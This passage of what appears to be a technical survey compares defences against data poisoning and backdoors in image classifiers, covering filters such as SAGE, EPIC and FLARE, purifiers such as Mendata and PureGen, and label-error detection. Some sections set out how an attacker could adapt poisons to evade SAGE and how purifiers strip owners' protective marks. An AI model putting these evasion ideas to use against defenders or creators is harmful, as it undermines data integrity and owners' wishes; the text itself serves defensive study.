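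Han and colleagues report τ as about 13 in one experiment and about 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. The difference matters even more with the full verified set, which has 20 clean images and only two poisons. If a suspect image is equally similar to both poisons, and equally similar to all the clean images, the poisons outweigh the clean images only if its similarity to them is higher by at least ln(10)/τ, which is 0.18 with τ = 13 and 0.65 with τ = 3.5. Anyone rebuilding SAGE from the paper would need to find out which value its detector used.

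### Results against 500 poisons

The main tests put 500 poisons into the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope targeted a model with a frozen encoder. A third triggerless attack, gradient matching, targeted a network trained from scratch. It alters the poisons so that training on them changes the network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would.

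Han and colleagues ran each attack at three strengths, with 20 trials per setting. With no defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials, gradient matching in 75–100%, and feature collision in 15–35%. In all nine settings, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons, removed between 769 and 995 images, and held attack success to 5% or less. These results are strong, but zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

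The paper gives two different counts of clean images wrongly removed. The count in its text is roughly 180 to 220 for three attacks at one strength, when the verified set covers every class. But subtracting the poisons from the total removals in its results table gives 347 to 506 for those same attacks and strength, and 272 to 506 across all nine settings. The higher counts are probably right, because they match the paper's figure of 35.4% to 50.8% for the share of removed images that were clean. They are between 0.5% and 1% of all the clean images.

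### Other filters on the same poisons

One of the filters in the comparison, EPIC, comes from Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. It needs no verified images and works during training. EPIC compares images by their gradients, which describe how each one would change the model. Within each class, it picks a set S of representative images that approximately minimises

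Σ min over j in S of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇Lⱼ‖

summed over all images i in the class, where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for image i. It then assigns every image to its nearest representative and drops any representative that attracts no other image. EPIC repeats this every few passes over the data.

The idea is that an effective poison has to move away from its own class towards the target. Each poison starts from a different image and takes a different path, so its gradient resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisons.

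The next table compares the filters when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Filter | Images removed | Poisons caught | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Bullseye Polytope | SAGE | 832 | 496 | 0% | 93.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 0% | 93.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | META-SIFT | 1,000 | 84 | 35% | 92.4% |
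| Bullseye Polytope | EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 15% | 94.6% |
| Gradient matching | None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Gradient matching | Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Gradient matching | META-SIFT | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE caught far more poisons than Deep k-NN, but Deep k-NN did well for a filter that needs no verified images. It removed only 205 to 406 images across all nine settings, so a user with no confirmed poisons would lose little data by trying it first.

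META-SIFT did worse partly because Zeng and colleagues designed it to select a small clean subset. Han and colleagues instead used it to discard a preset number of images, the 1,000 it ranked lowest.

Against gradient matching, EPIC cut attack success from 95% to 5%, even though it removed 40% of the dataset and caught only 60 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would catch about 200. EPIC's paper offers a likely explanation. When a network trains from scratch, only about 8% of gradient-matching poisons (40 out of 500) are responsible for the attack's success, and EPIC may have caught most of those. With a frozen encoder, about 90% of Bullseye Polytope poisons contribute to the attack. An attacker can make most poisons effective in that setting because matching only the inputs to the last layer is much easier than matching the gradient of an entire network.

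EPIC might also have removed fewer images with different settings. In their own tests on gradient matching, Yang and colleagues cut attack success from 45% to 2.3% with the gentlest setting, which gave 92.5% accuracy. The most aggressive setting cut attack success to 0.7% but gave 87.1% accuracy. Han and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 88%, which is closer to the result from the most aggressive setting.

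### What the accuracy figures can show

With a frozen encoder, EPIC removed more than 9,000 images and kept accuracy at 94.6–94.7%, while SAGE removed fewer than 1,000 and had accuracy between 92.6% and 94.3%. Taken at face value, this suggests that discarding a fifth of the dataset does no harm.

The encoder had probably already learned the ten classes. With no defence, accuracy was 94.6% with the encoder frozen and 94.9% with the whole network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Such a small gap would be surprising if the encoder had never seen those classes. If it had learned them, the last layers would need few examples, as in the 500-image tests. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how far accuracy would fall if someone lost a fifth of their data and their classes were new to the encoder.

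The figures for training from scratch are also hard to interpret, because accuracy fell by about five points after SAGE removed less than 2% of the images, and by as much after Deep k-NN removed fewer than 250. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, Deep k-NN removed about 220 images and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.8%.

Losing so few images is very unlikely to do that much damage. When the SCR team retrained networks on filtered data, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of training on the full clean dataset. Han and colleagues may have trained the filtered and unfiltered models differently, which could explain the damage. The number of clean images removed is therefore better evidence of a filter's harm than these accuracy figures.

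Overall accuracy can hide damage to one class. On CIFAR-10, a network trained after SCR filtering was 94.6% accurate overall, compared with 94.9% when Yang and colleagues removed all the poisons and nothing else. The gap was larger in the class that the attacker had targeted, where accuracy was 93.0% compared with 95.3%. SAGE may have a similar effect, because clean images from the targeted class are the most likely to resemble the known poisons. Its published results don't break accuracy down by class.

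### Weaker results on Tiny ImageNet and backdoors

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE removed 187 images, including 126 of the 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. Attack success fell from 30% (six of 20 trials) to 10% (two of 20), a difference that could easily be due to chance. EPIC removed about 40,000 images and left attack success at 30%.

The number of classes may explain why SAGE missed half the poisons. With 200 classes, two clean images per class would make 400 clean references. If the verified set still had only two poisons, a suspect image's similarity to the poisons would have to exceed its similarity to the clean images by 0.41, instead of 0.18, for the poisons to outweigh the clean images (with τ = 13).

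SAGE was also much less effective when the poisons carried a backdoor. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each using 500 poisons in a class of 5,000. One was Narcissus, which META-SIFT was also tested against. The other three came from Wicked Oddities, a method that chooses which target-class images to put an existing trigger on, because some images help the attack more than others.

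| Attack | Attack success, no defence | SAGE: attack success | SAGE: accuracy | Confusion training: attack success | FLARE: attack success | FLARE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% | 80.7% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 56.8% | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 49.4% |

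An attack that still works 13% to 46% of the time is a serious problem, because the attacker can try the trigger on as many images as they like. SAGE's extractor probably causes some of the difficulty because it learned to group images by subject, so it may represent a bird with a faint trigger much like any other bird.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reduced attack success the most on the three Wicked attacks, but the resulting model was wrong about half the time. The filter first trains a network on the suspect data. For each image, it collects the most abnormal value from every feature map in the network's hidden layers. It then splits the whole dataset into two clusters and removes the one that holds together better as the density required to form a cluster rises. Poisons should form that cluster because they share a trigger.

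In Hou and colleagues' own tests, FLARE caught nearly all the poisons in most attacks and removed almost no clean images. Their main tests poisoned 10% of the dataset, and another test went down to 2%. The backdoor attacks in Han and colleagues' tests poisoned only 1%.

A low poisoning rate can't be the only reason for the difference. The SCR paper tested FLARE on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and FLARE's recall averaged 41%. It caught 97.8% of Blended poisons when they made up 1% of the dataset, but only 0.9% of poisons from an attack called SSBA when they made up 5%. In the SSBA test, it also removed half of the clean images, so it evidently chose the wrong cluster.

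A few confirmed poisons could prevent that mistake. If both known poisons were in the cluster FLARE selected to keep, the user would know something had gone wrong. None of these papers tested FLARE with known poisons.

### Why the clean images should cover every class

Han and colleagues also varied how they chose the clean references. When these covered every class equally, two known poisons were enough for SAGE to find most of the others. With randomly chosen references, it needed about five known poisons to do as well, and it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

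Coverage matters because the voting formula compares each image with both the known poisons and the clean references. Suppose the known poisons are altered pictures of birds, and the verified set contains no clean birds. An ordinary bird picture may then resemble the poisons more than it resembles any clean reference, in which case SAGE will remove it. Including clean birds in the verified set would give that picture a closer clean match. A random draw of 20 images from ten equal classes leaves out 1.2 classes on average.

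A similar effect occurs when training the extractor. When Han and colleagues used only 22 references to represent the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, most images had no reference from their own class, and τ fell to zero, which makes every reference count equally. Two poisons among 22 verified images would then give every suspect image a poison probability of 9%, and SAGE would remove nothing.

### Using SAGE on a small dataset

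Only the verified images were scarce in these experiments. Han and colleagues say they followed the benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), whose frozen-encoder test on CIFAR-10 has 2,500 training images and 25 poisons. But EPIC removed more than 9,000 images in SAGE's version of the test, so the training set must have been much larger. The results also can't simply be scaled down to a smaller dataset, because when Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the dataset's size and kept the poisoned share at 1%, attack success varied with no consistent pattern.

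SAGE has one advantage for small datasets because it scores each image using only the extractor and the verified set. It doesn't need a large group of poisons to form a cluster or thousands of clean images to estimate an average. If SAGE kept 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate on 600 images with six poisons, it would remove about six poisons and six clean images.

Those rates might not hold for a specialised task. The extractor was trained on everyday photographs, and Han and colleagues warn that it may do worse on medical images. A user could train another extractor on a large labelled collection of similar scans, but such a collection may not exist.

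### What it costs to find two poisons

The bigger obstacle for most users is getting the confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues suggest having a forensic expert carefully inspect images but don't estimate how many the expert would have to examine.

In the inspection study by Zeng and colleagues, annotators missed 86% of poisons with altered images and correct labels. If 1% of images are poisons and an inspector misses the same share, the chance that a randomly chosen image is a poison and the inspector spots it is 0.01 × 0.14, or 0.14%. By this rough calculation, which comes from none of these papers, finding two poisons would take about 1,400 inspections on average. At the study's false alarm rate, the inspector would also flag about 130 clean images and would still have to work out which two of the flagged images were poisons.

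An inspector who looked at all 600 images in a dataset with six poisons would have only about a 20% chance of spotting two or more. An expert with more time and better tools than the annotators had might do much better. Evidence from outside the dataset would help too, for example if the user learns that one contributor uploaded altered files.

Another option is to start from a mistake the trained model makes. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traces abnormal behaviour back to the training samples responsible, using as little as one affected test image. This avoids searching the dataset by eye, but someone has to notice the attack first. With a triggerless attack, they may not notice it until it has succeeded.

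The 20 references treated as clean also have to be free of poisons, and the experiments didn't test what happens if one isn't. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the poisons made up a tenth of one class. If inspectors missed poisons as often as in Zeng and colleagues' study, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the two "clean" references from that class was a poison.

SAGE might still work despite one such mistake. If a suspect image is equally similar to two known poisons and one poison that the inspector marked as clean, its poison probability is at most two thirds, which can be enough for removal. If both clean references from that class are poisons, the probability can't exceed one half, and the weight of the other clean images would lower it below the threshold.

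### An attacker who expects SAGE

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but don't test any. An attacker could make the poisons less similar to the ones a user is likely to confirm, or more similar to clean images. They argue that this is difficult because the attacker may not have the extractor's weights and can't know which images the user will verify.

The first obstacle is fairly weak if the user follows the published method, because the attacker can train a similar extractor on CIFAR-100 in half an hour. The second may also be weaker than it looks, because the attacker might not need to know which two birds the user checked. The adaptive attack on T-Core succeeded by imitating the average features of likely clean images, and a similar attack on SAGE could imitate the average features of clean bird images.

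Han and colleagues consider another strategy more fundamental, in which the attacker makes the poisons unlike each other. SAGE can find the remaining poisons only if they resemble the confirmed ones, so a varied set could defeat it even if the attacker knew nothing about the extractor. More variety would probably make each poison less effective, and Han and colleagues leave open how effective the attack would remain.

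## Repairing suspect images instead of discarding them

SAGE and most of the filters described before it delete whatever they flag, including clean images flagged by mistake. In the earlier example with 600 images, the filter deleted 29 clean images along with 11 contaminated ones. Purification would keep all 40 and alter each one enough to break any attack hidden in it.

Repair is easiest to justify for clean-label poisons. Many change each pixel by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, so a poisoned photograph of a rare skin condition still shows the condition and has the right label. If a class has only 30 images, deleting three removes a tenth of its examples, while a good repair would keep most of their useful information.

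### Mendata: moving images towards a reference set

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) starts from a small reference set that is mostly clean. A model trained on that set alone would probably not learn the attack, so *Mendata* alters the remaining images until, as a group, they resemble the reference set. It compares the two groups using features extracted by an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet.

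Their measure of resemblance is the Wasserstein distance. Picture the features of each group as a pile of earth. The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. An equivalent definition is easier to compute:

W(P, R) = max over h of (average of h over P − average of h over R)

P is the group under repair and R is the reference set. The function h scores each image's features, and two images' scores can differ by no more than the distance between their features. Suppose each image has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 in P and 2 and 3 in R. Adding 2 to both values in P turns it into R, so the distance between P and R is 2. The function h(v) = −v gives average scores of −0.5 for P and −2.5 for R, which also differ by 2.

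Mendata uses a small neural network as h and solves a min-max problem:

minimise over δ, maximise over h: average of h(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) − average of h(f(rⱼ)) + λ Σ‖δᵢ‖²

Here f is the encoder, xᵢ is a suspect image, δᵢ is the change to its pixels, and rⱼ is a reference image. The maximisation finds how the groups differ, and the minimisation reduces that difference. The last term penalises large changes. The procedure alternates between the two:

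1. Train h to give high scores to the suspect images and low scores to the reference images.
2. Take the highest-scoring suspect images (5% of them on CIFAR-10) and change their pixels slightly to lower their scores.
3. Repeat for up to 30 rounds.
4. Double all the accumulated changes, to make sure they overwhelm the attacker's.
5. Train the final model on the repaired images and the unaltered reference set.

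In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to zero and relied on the limit of 30 rounds to keep the changes small.

### How well Mendata worked

Huang and colleagues tested Mendata against gradient matching, in both its triggerless and backdoor versions. The attacker altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or 250 of 25,000 images from 50 Tiny ImageNet classes. In the results below, the reference set held a tenth of the clean images and no poisons. The researchers chose the strength of the random noise so that models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with Mendata.

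| Dataset | Treatment | Triggerless: accuracy | Triggerless: successes in 20 trials | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.97% | 17 | 91.93% | 89.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reference set only | 56.17% | 1 | 56.05% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 90.59% | 4 | 90.55% | 35.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mendata | 91.44% | 0 | 91.30% | 2.76% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 61.32% | 18 | 61.08% | 81.09% |
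| Tiny ImageNet | Reference set only | 20.36% | 0 | 21.51% | 0.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random noise | 59.00% | 16 | 59.40% | 65.69% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mendata | 59.31% | 1 | 59.24% | 3.89% |

Mendata stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered accuracy by two points or less. On CIFAR-10, the gap between 56% accuracy after discarding 90% of the data and 91% after repair exaggerates the benefit of repair, because few users would discard that much. Ordinary filters are a fairer comparison. On the triggerless CIFAR-10 attack, Deep k-NN gave 86.36% accuracy and let three of 20 attacks succeed, while EPIC gave 88.42% and let five succeed.

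Mendata is sensitive to poisoned images in its reference set. With a larger reference set of about 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor succeeded 2.59% of the time when all the images were clean and 31.94% when about 135 were poisoned. Mendata doesn't repair its reference images, so more than a quarter of the attacker's 500 poisoned images went into training unchanged.

The reference set should also be varied. When Huang and colleagues filled it with the 500 images per class whose labels best matched their neighbours', accuracy after repair was about 86%, compared with 91% for a random clean selection of similar size. Mendata did no better than random noise in that test. The selected images were probably the most typical of their class, so the repair may have erased some of the variety in the other images. A set chosen by META-SIFT might have the same weakness, since META-SIFT also favours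 images that are easy for a model to classify.

Huang and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so their experiments don't test fine-tuning. Mendata also ignores labels when it compares the two groups. A frozen encoder places a feature-collision ship among the frogs, and the reference set contains plenty of frogs, so the poison would probably not stand out and Mendata might leave it unchanged. Comparing each class separately could fix this but would leave fewer images for each comparison. The smallest reference set in the experiments had more than 1,200 images, more than twice the size of the whole 600-image dataset.

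### Purification with generative models

*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a reference set by using generative models, which are networks that learn what natural images look like, and tests two kinds.

The diffusion version adds enough random noise to an image to drown a faint poison. A network then removes the noise and redraws the missing detail. The energy-based version uses a network G that gives natural-looking images a low value, called energy, and repeats a small step:

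x ← x − s∇G(x) + √(2s)·ε

Here x is the image, s is the step size and ε is random noise. The middle term makes the image look more natural, and the noise helps remove the attacker's pattern. After about 150 steps, a typical poisoned image was closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. Far too many steps would turn it into a different picture.

Bhat and colleagues tested both versions, as well as JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, on fine-tuning with Bullseye Polytope poisons. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

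| Treatment | Whole network fine-tuned, 10% poisons | Frozen encoder unknown to attacker, 10% poisons | Frozen encoder known to attacker, 1% poisons, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% / 89.8% | 94% / 83.6% | 98% / 70.1% |
| JPEG | 0% / 90.4% | 0% / 92.4% | 8% / 50.4% |
| Diffusion | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.8% | 9% / 54.5% |
| Energy-based | 0% / 87.5% | 0% / 92.4% | 6% / 65.0% |

In the middle column, purification raised accuracy by about ten points, presumably because so many poisons had also damaged the model's performance on ordinary images. In the last column, every treatment reduced accuracy, and diffusion reduced it by more than 15 points.

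JPEG compression did surprisingly well in the first two tests. It needs no training data that an attacker could poison, and it takes almost no time. For someone with a few hundred images, it is a sensible baseline to try before a generative model.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster purifier that compresses each image into an 8×8 grid of codes, chosen from 512 learned patterns, and redraws the image from those codes. The codes can describe the main content but have little room for a precise, faint poison. In the whole-network test from the first column, this cut attack success from 46% to 0% with 91.4% accuracy, about the same as diffusion. It is over 50 times faster than diffusion because it needs one pass per image instead of hundreds of steps.

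Against the clean-label backdoor attack Narcissus, PureVQ-GAN cut attack success from 44% to 1.6% and kept accuracy at 94.6%, compared with 91.0% for diffusion. But Branch and colleagues also recommend purifying test images, which could remove the trigger from them, so cleaner training data may not explain the whole drop in attack success.

### Correcting the label

Repairing an image's pixels does not correct its label if the attacker changed that too. Removing the patch from an image of a truck labelled "bird" may remove the backdoor, but it leaves an ordinary label error in the dataset.

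*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) repairs both the image and the label. In each of five rounds, the method adds noise to an image, removes it, and keeps ten partly restored versions. A classifier trained on the suspect dataset then labels all 50 versions. It should label an ordinary image of a bird "bird" every time. If the image contains a trigger that makes the classifier call it an "aeroplane", the prediction should change to "bird" once the noise has destroyed the trigger.

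That change marks the image as suspicious and suggests its true label. DataElixir uses these changes to identify the class the attacker targeted, and it repairs suspicious images only in that class. In doubtful cases, it trains a new classifier on the data cleaned so far. If this classifier's prediction matches the most common label among the 50 versions, DataElixir accepts that label immediately. Otherwise, it waits until it has trained the classifier further.

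Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, attack success averaged 1.51%. Accuracy averaged 93.35%, slightly higher than with no defence. After repair, an average of 98.1% of labels were correct on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on Tiny ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether these figures cover the whole dataset or only the repaired images. If they cover all of Tiny ImageNet, where 10% of the labels were wrong before repair, about half of those were still wrong afterwards.

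DataElixir's detection rate would not show this, because it counts a poisoned image as detected whenever the label changes, even if the new label is also wrong. New labels are likely to be even less reliable on a small dataset, because the classifier has only a few examples of each class to learn from. A person who knows the subject could check them.

### What the purifier learns from

A generative purifier must itself be trained, usually on tens of thousands of images. To clean CIFAR-10, Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on 70,000 ImageNet photographs. They avoided CIFAR-10 because it contains the clean originals of the poisoned images, and they call a purifier trained on it a "cheating" baseline. Zhou and colleagues used such a purifier for their main CIFAR-10 results, though attack success also stayed below 1% when they switched to one trained on ImageNet.

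A purifier trained on a different kind of image can work, but the repaired pictures may be worse. Zhou and colleagues got 89–91% accuracy with a purifier trained on celebrity faces and 92–93% with one trained on ImageNet. Bhat and colleagues found that their energy-based purifier performed better than diffusion under this mismatch. None of these tests used medical images such as chest scans, which differ much more from everyday photographs than one photo collection does from another.

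If the purifier's own training data contains the attacker's trigger, it may learn to treat the trigger as a normal part of an image. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images poisoned by BadNets and then used it to clean a dataset with the same poisons. The attack still worked 99.76% of the time. The same purifier stopped four other attacks, so they suggest training on data from varied sources when no trustworthy source is available.

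Other results are less alarming. Bhat and colleagues put Narcissus poisons in every class of their purifiers' training data. For the strongest version of the attack, the success rate after energy-based purification rose from 8.7% to 17.7%, while diffusion still held it to about 3%. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the suspect dataset. They argue that this is safe because 99% of the images were clean. That argument would be weaker for a dataset with 10% poisons.

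A large purifier trained on only 600 suspect images could memorise them, poisons included. PureVQ-GAN's largest version, for example, has 300 million parameters. *ECLIPSE* (2024) describes a possible compromise, in which the user enlarges a very small clean set and trains a diffusion model on the result. For most small datasets, a purifier that someone else trained on a large, reputable collection seems more practical. Once trained, PureGen took about 15 minutes to clean 50,000 small images on specialised hardware with its energy-based version and 70 minutes with diffusion, so 600 such images would take under a minute.

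### Lost detail and surviving poisons

Purifiers remove fine detail because faint poisons are found there. On Tiny ImageNet, diffusion lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 50.5%, while the energy-based version, which stays closer to the original image, lowered it only to 63.3%. PureVQ-GAN includes a second network that pushes the purifier towards sharper images. When Branch and colleagues trained a version without it, the defence remained strong, but the images were blurry and the classifier trained on them was less accurate.

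A purified image can look sharp and still be wrong, because a purifier fills gaps with whatever its training images make likely. It could smooth away a small lesion or draw healthy tissue over it. To try to protect an image's content, *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) lists what the image shows, such as "church" and "tower", before blurring it, then uses the list to guide the redrawing. The method is for images sent to a model already in use, but the same idea might help with training images if the tagging model can recognize what they show.

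Repairing only the most suspicious images reduces the damage. In one test, Bhat and colleagues used energy to pick out the images that looked least natural and purified only those. Against a strong Narcissus attack on 1% of the dataset, accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 86.2% when diffusion purified every image. Attack success was nearly the same, at 5.7% and 5.2% respectively. A clean image flagged by mistake loses some detail but stays in the dataset. However, choosing how many images to purify took extensive tuning, which would be hard to repeat without knowing the attack.

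Strong poisons can survive repair. When Narcissus altered every image in its target class by up to 16, the attack still succeeded 69.4% of the time after diffusion and 53.8% of the time after the best combination of methods. With no unaltered images in the class, even a faint remnant of the pattern may be the most consistent feature for the model to learn. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the amount of noise, because too little left the trigger in place and too much damaged the picture.

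A large visible trigger is also hard to remove, because noise strong enough to erase it would erase much of the rest of the image. A purifier might keep a trigger that is a real object, such as a pair of sunglasses, since it belongs in a natural photograph. Even an invisible trigger can survive. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports one that still worked 51% to 82% of the time after DataElixir had cleaned the data.

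### UltraClean: using denoising to decide what to remove

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, use image repair only as a test. They train a model on the suspect dataset, make two denoised copies of every image, and check how much the model's predictions change. One copy replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The other averages pixels whose surroundings look alike. The suspicion score is

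s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where v is the list of class probabilities for the original image, and v₁ and v₂ are the lists for the copies. Each term adds up the differences over all the classes, so the score runs from 0 to 4. If a trigger makes the model call a truck an "automobile", and denoising disrupts the trigger, the prediction may swing back to "truck" and give a high score. Zhao and Lao delete a chosen share of the dataset, starting with the highest scores, and retrain on the original versions of the rest, which therefore lose no detail.

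On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, UltraClean caught 94.4% of the BadNets images. Attack success fell from 100% to 0.83%, and accuracy from 85.27% to 83.91%. In a class-by-class comparison with spectral signatures, UltraClean cut attack success from 17% to zero for one class but only from 68% to 62% for another, where it missed about half the poisons.

UltraClean could suit a frozen encoder better than the detectors that T-Core was designed to replace. Those detectors need the poisons' features to stand out, whereas UltraClean only needs the trigger to change the prediction, which it must do for the backdoor to work. This reasoning doesn't extend to triggerless poisons. The model already classifies an altered ship as a ship and will probably still do so after denoising, so the score would stay low. Like the centroid filter, UltraClean deletes a share that the user sets in advance. Removing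 10% of a 600-image dataset with 12 poisons would discard at least 48 clean images.

### Images that their owners altered on purpose

Some people alter images before they reach a training set to protect their own work. An owner can add faint marks that later help prove that someone trained a model on the images, or make changes meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. Bhat and colleagues note that researchers have explored the second method as a way for artists and other creators to prevent unauthorized use of their work while the law remains unsettled.

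A purifier can't distinguish an owner's marks from an attack, because both are small alterations to the pixels. Huang and colleagues showed this with Radioactive Data, a method for marking images. In 20 trials on CIFAR-100, the owner could detect that a model had trained on the marked images every time before purification with Mendata, but only four times afterward. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Mendata can serve as an attack on such methods, but argue that publishing it lets researchers test how robust the marks are.

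Bhat and colleagues accept that poisons can have ethical uses. They limited their tests on poisons that prevent learning, because these leave no hidden weakness in a model and it is unclear whether the benefits of defeating them outweigh the harm. In their one such test, purification raised accuracy from 11% to 85%, so this harm is a practical concern. They justify publishing purifiers by pointing to fields such as healthcare and self-driving vehicles, where a poisoned model could do serious harm.

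The disagreement is largely about permission. A hospital that purifies scans it has the right to use isn't overriding anyone's wishes. But someone who collected pictures from the web can't tell from the pixels whether an alteration is an attack or an owner's attempt to keep the image out of training. Repairing a suspect image instead of deleting it could therefore train the model on work against its owner's wishes.

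## Mislabelled and rare images: the cost of removing the wrong ones

Wrong labels, blurred photographs and off-topic pictures usually get into a dataset by accident. Nobody designed them to escape a filter, so in that respect they are easier to deal with than poisons. But filters often mistake good images of rare things for bad ones, and a small dataset may contain only one or two images of each.

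### Why rare images look like errors

A collection of skin photographs might include three images labelled "melanoma": a harmless mole that someone labelled wrongly, a photograph too blurred to show anything clearly, and a real melanoma of an unusual, pale kind. A model trained on the rest of the collection would give "melanoma" a low probability for all three, so their loss would be high. They would also have few neighbours in feature space with the same label, so a neighbour vote would probably reject them too.

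If the collection contained 20 pale melanomas, they would be each other's neighbours and a model could learn what they look like. With only one such image, nothing in the dataset shows that its label is right.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested a theory about such images. According to the theory, most image collections contain many small subgroups, and a model can classify a rare subgroup correctly only by memorising the few examples it has. Those examples can be statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones, so a model that learns the rare cases has to memorise some errors as well. The theory defines how far a model memorises training image i, with label y, as

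mem(i) = P(model predicts y for i after training with i) − P(model predicts y for i after training without i)

Networks fit nearly all their training images, so the first probability is usually close to 1. The score is therefore high when the label is hard to predict from the other images. Feldman and Zhang found a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among the images with scores near 1.

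### What happens when the memorised images go

Calculating these scores exactly would mean retraining without each image in turn. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. They used the same networks to estimate how much each training image helped with each test image.

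About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The images that a loss-based filter would be most likely to flag therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

On CIFAR-100, the researchers looked for memorised training images that raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. The pairs included 888 different test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. When the researchers removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, and retrained, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to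 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

A user who saw only the overall figure might accept a drop of two and a half points without realising that the model had lost much of its ability to recognise certain rare cases. However, the experiment probably overstates the harm a typical filter would do, because Feldman and Zhang removed images they already knew were useful. Some pairs were also near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so the training image helped partly because of how people collected the data.

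These networks were trained in full. In another test, Feldman and Zhang trained only a last layer, using features from a network that had already learned from all of CIFAR-100, including the rare images and their labels. Just 38 images then had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the fully trained networks. Rare images may still matter when the frozen encoder is a public one, because it has never seen the user's labels.

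### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find wrong labels with any classifier that gives probabilities:

1. Split the dataset into four parts. Train on three of them and predict the labels of the fourth, then repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the images labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
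3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. Flag the image if that class differs from its label.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". An image labelled "fox" with probabilities of 0.1 for fox and 0.85 for dog gets flagged. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.7, neither class reaches its threshold and the image stays, although "dog" is the more likely label. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about some classes or when the classes differ in size.

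The thresholds also protect some rare images, because an image reaches none of them if the model has low confidence in every class. For the same reason, the method can miss blurred and off-topic pictures. It would still flag a pale melanoma that looks very much like a harmless mole. Images that a model can classify only by memorising them are at particular risk of being flagged, because the first-step model has never trained on the images it classifies.

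In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, confident learning caught 86–88% of the errors, but about a third of the images it flagged had correct labels. That means it removed roughly 4,000 of the 40,000 correctly labelled images. The cleaning was still worthwhile, since accuracy after retraining rose from about 78% to 91%.

Removing the flagged images helped much less on ImageNet, where nobody had added errors, and improved accuracy only slightly. People checked 500 of the flagged images and found a real problem with 58%, including plain errors, pictures of more than one object, and overlapping classes such as "missile" and "projectile". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not closely match the ones people recognised.

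The method is less reliable for small classes. If a class has eight images, each model in the first step trains on about six of them, and the threshold is an average of only eight probabilities. One or two wrong labels can noticeably change the threshold.

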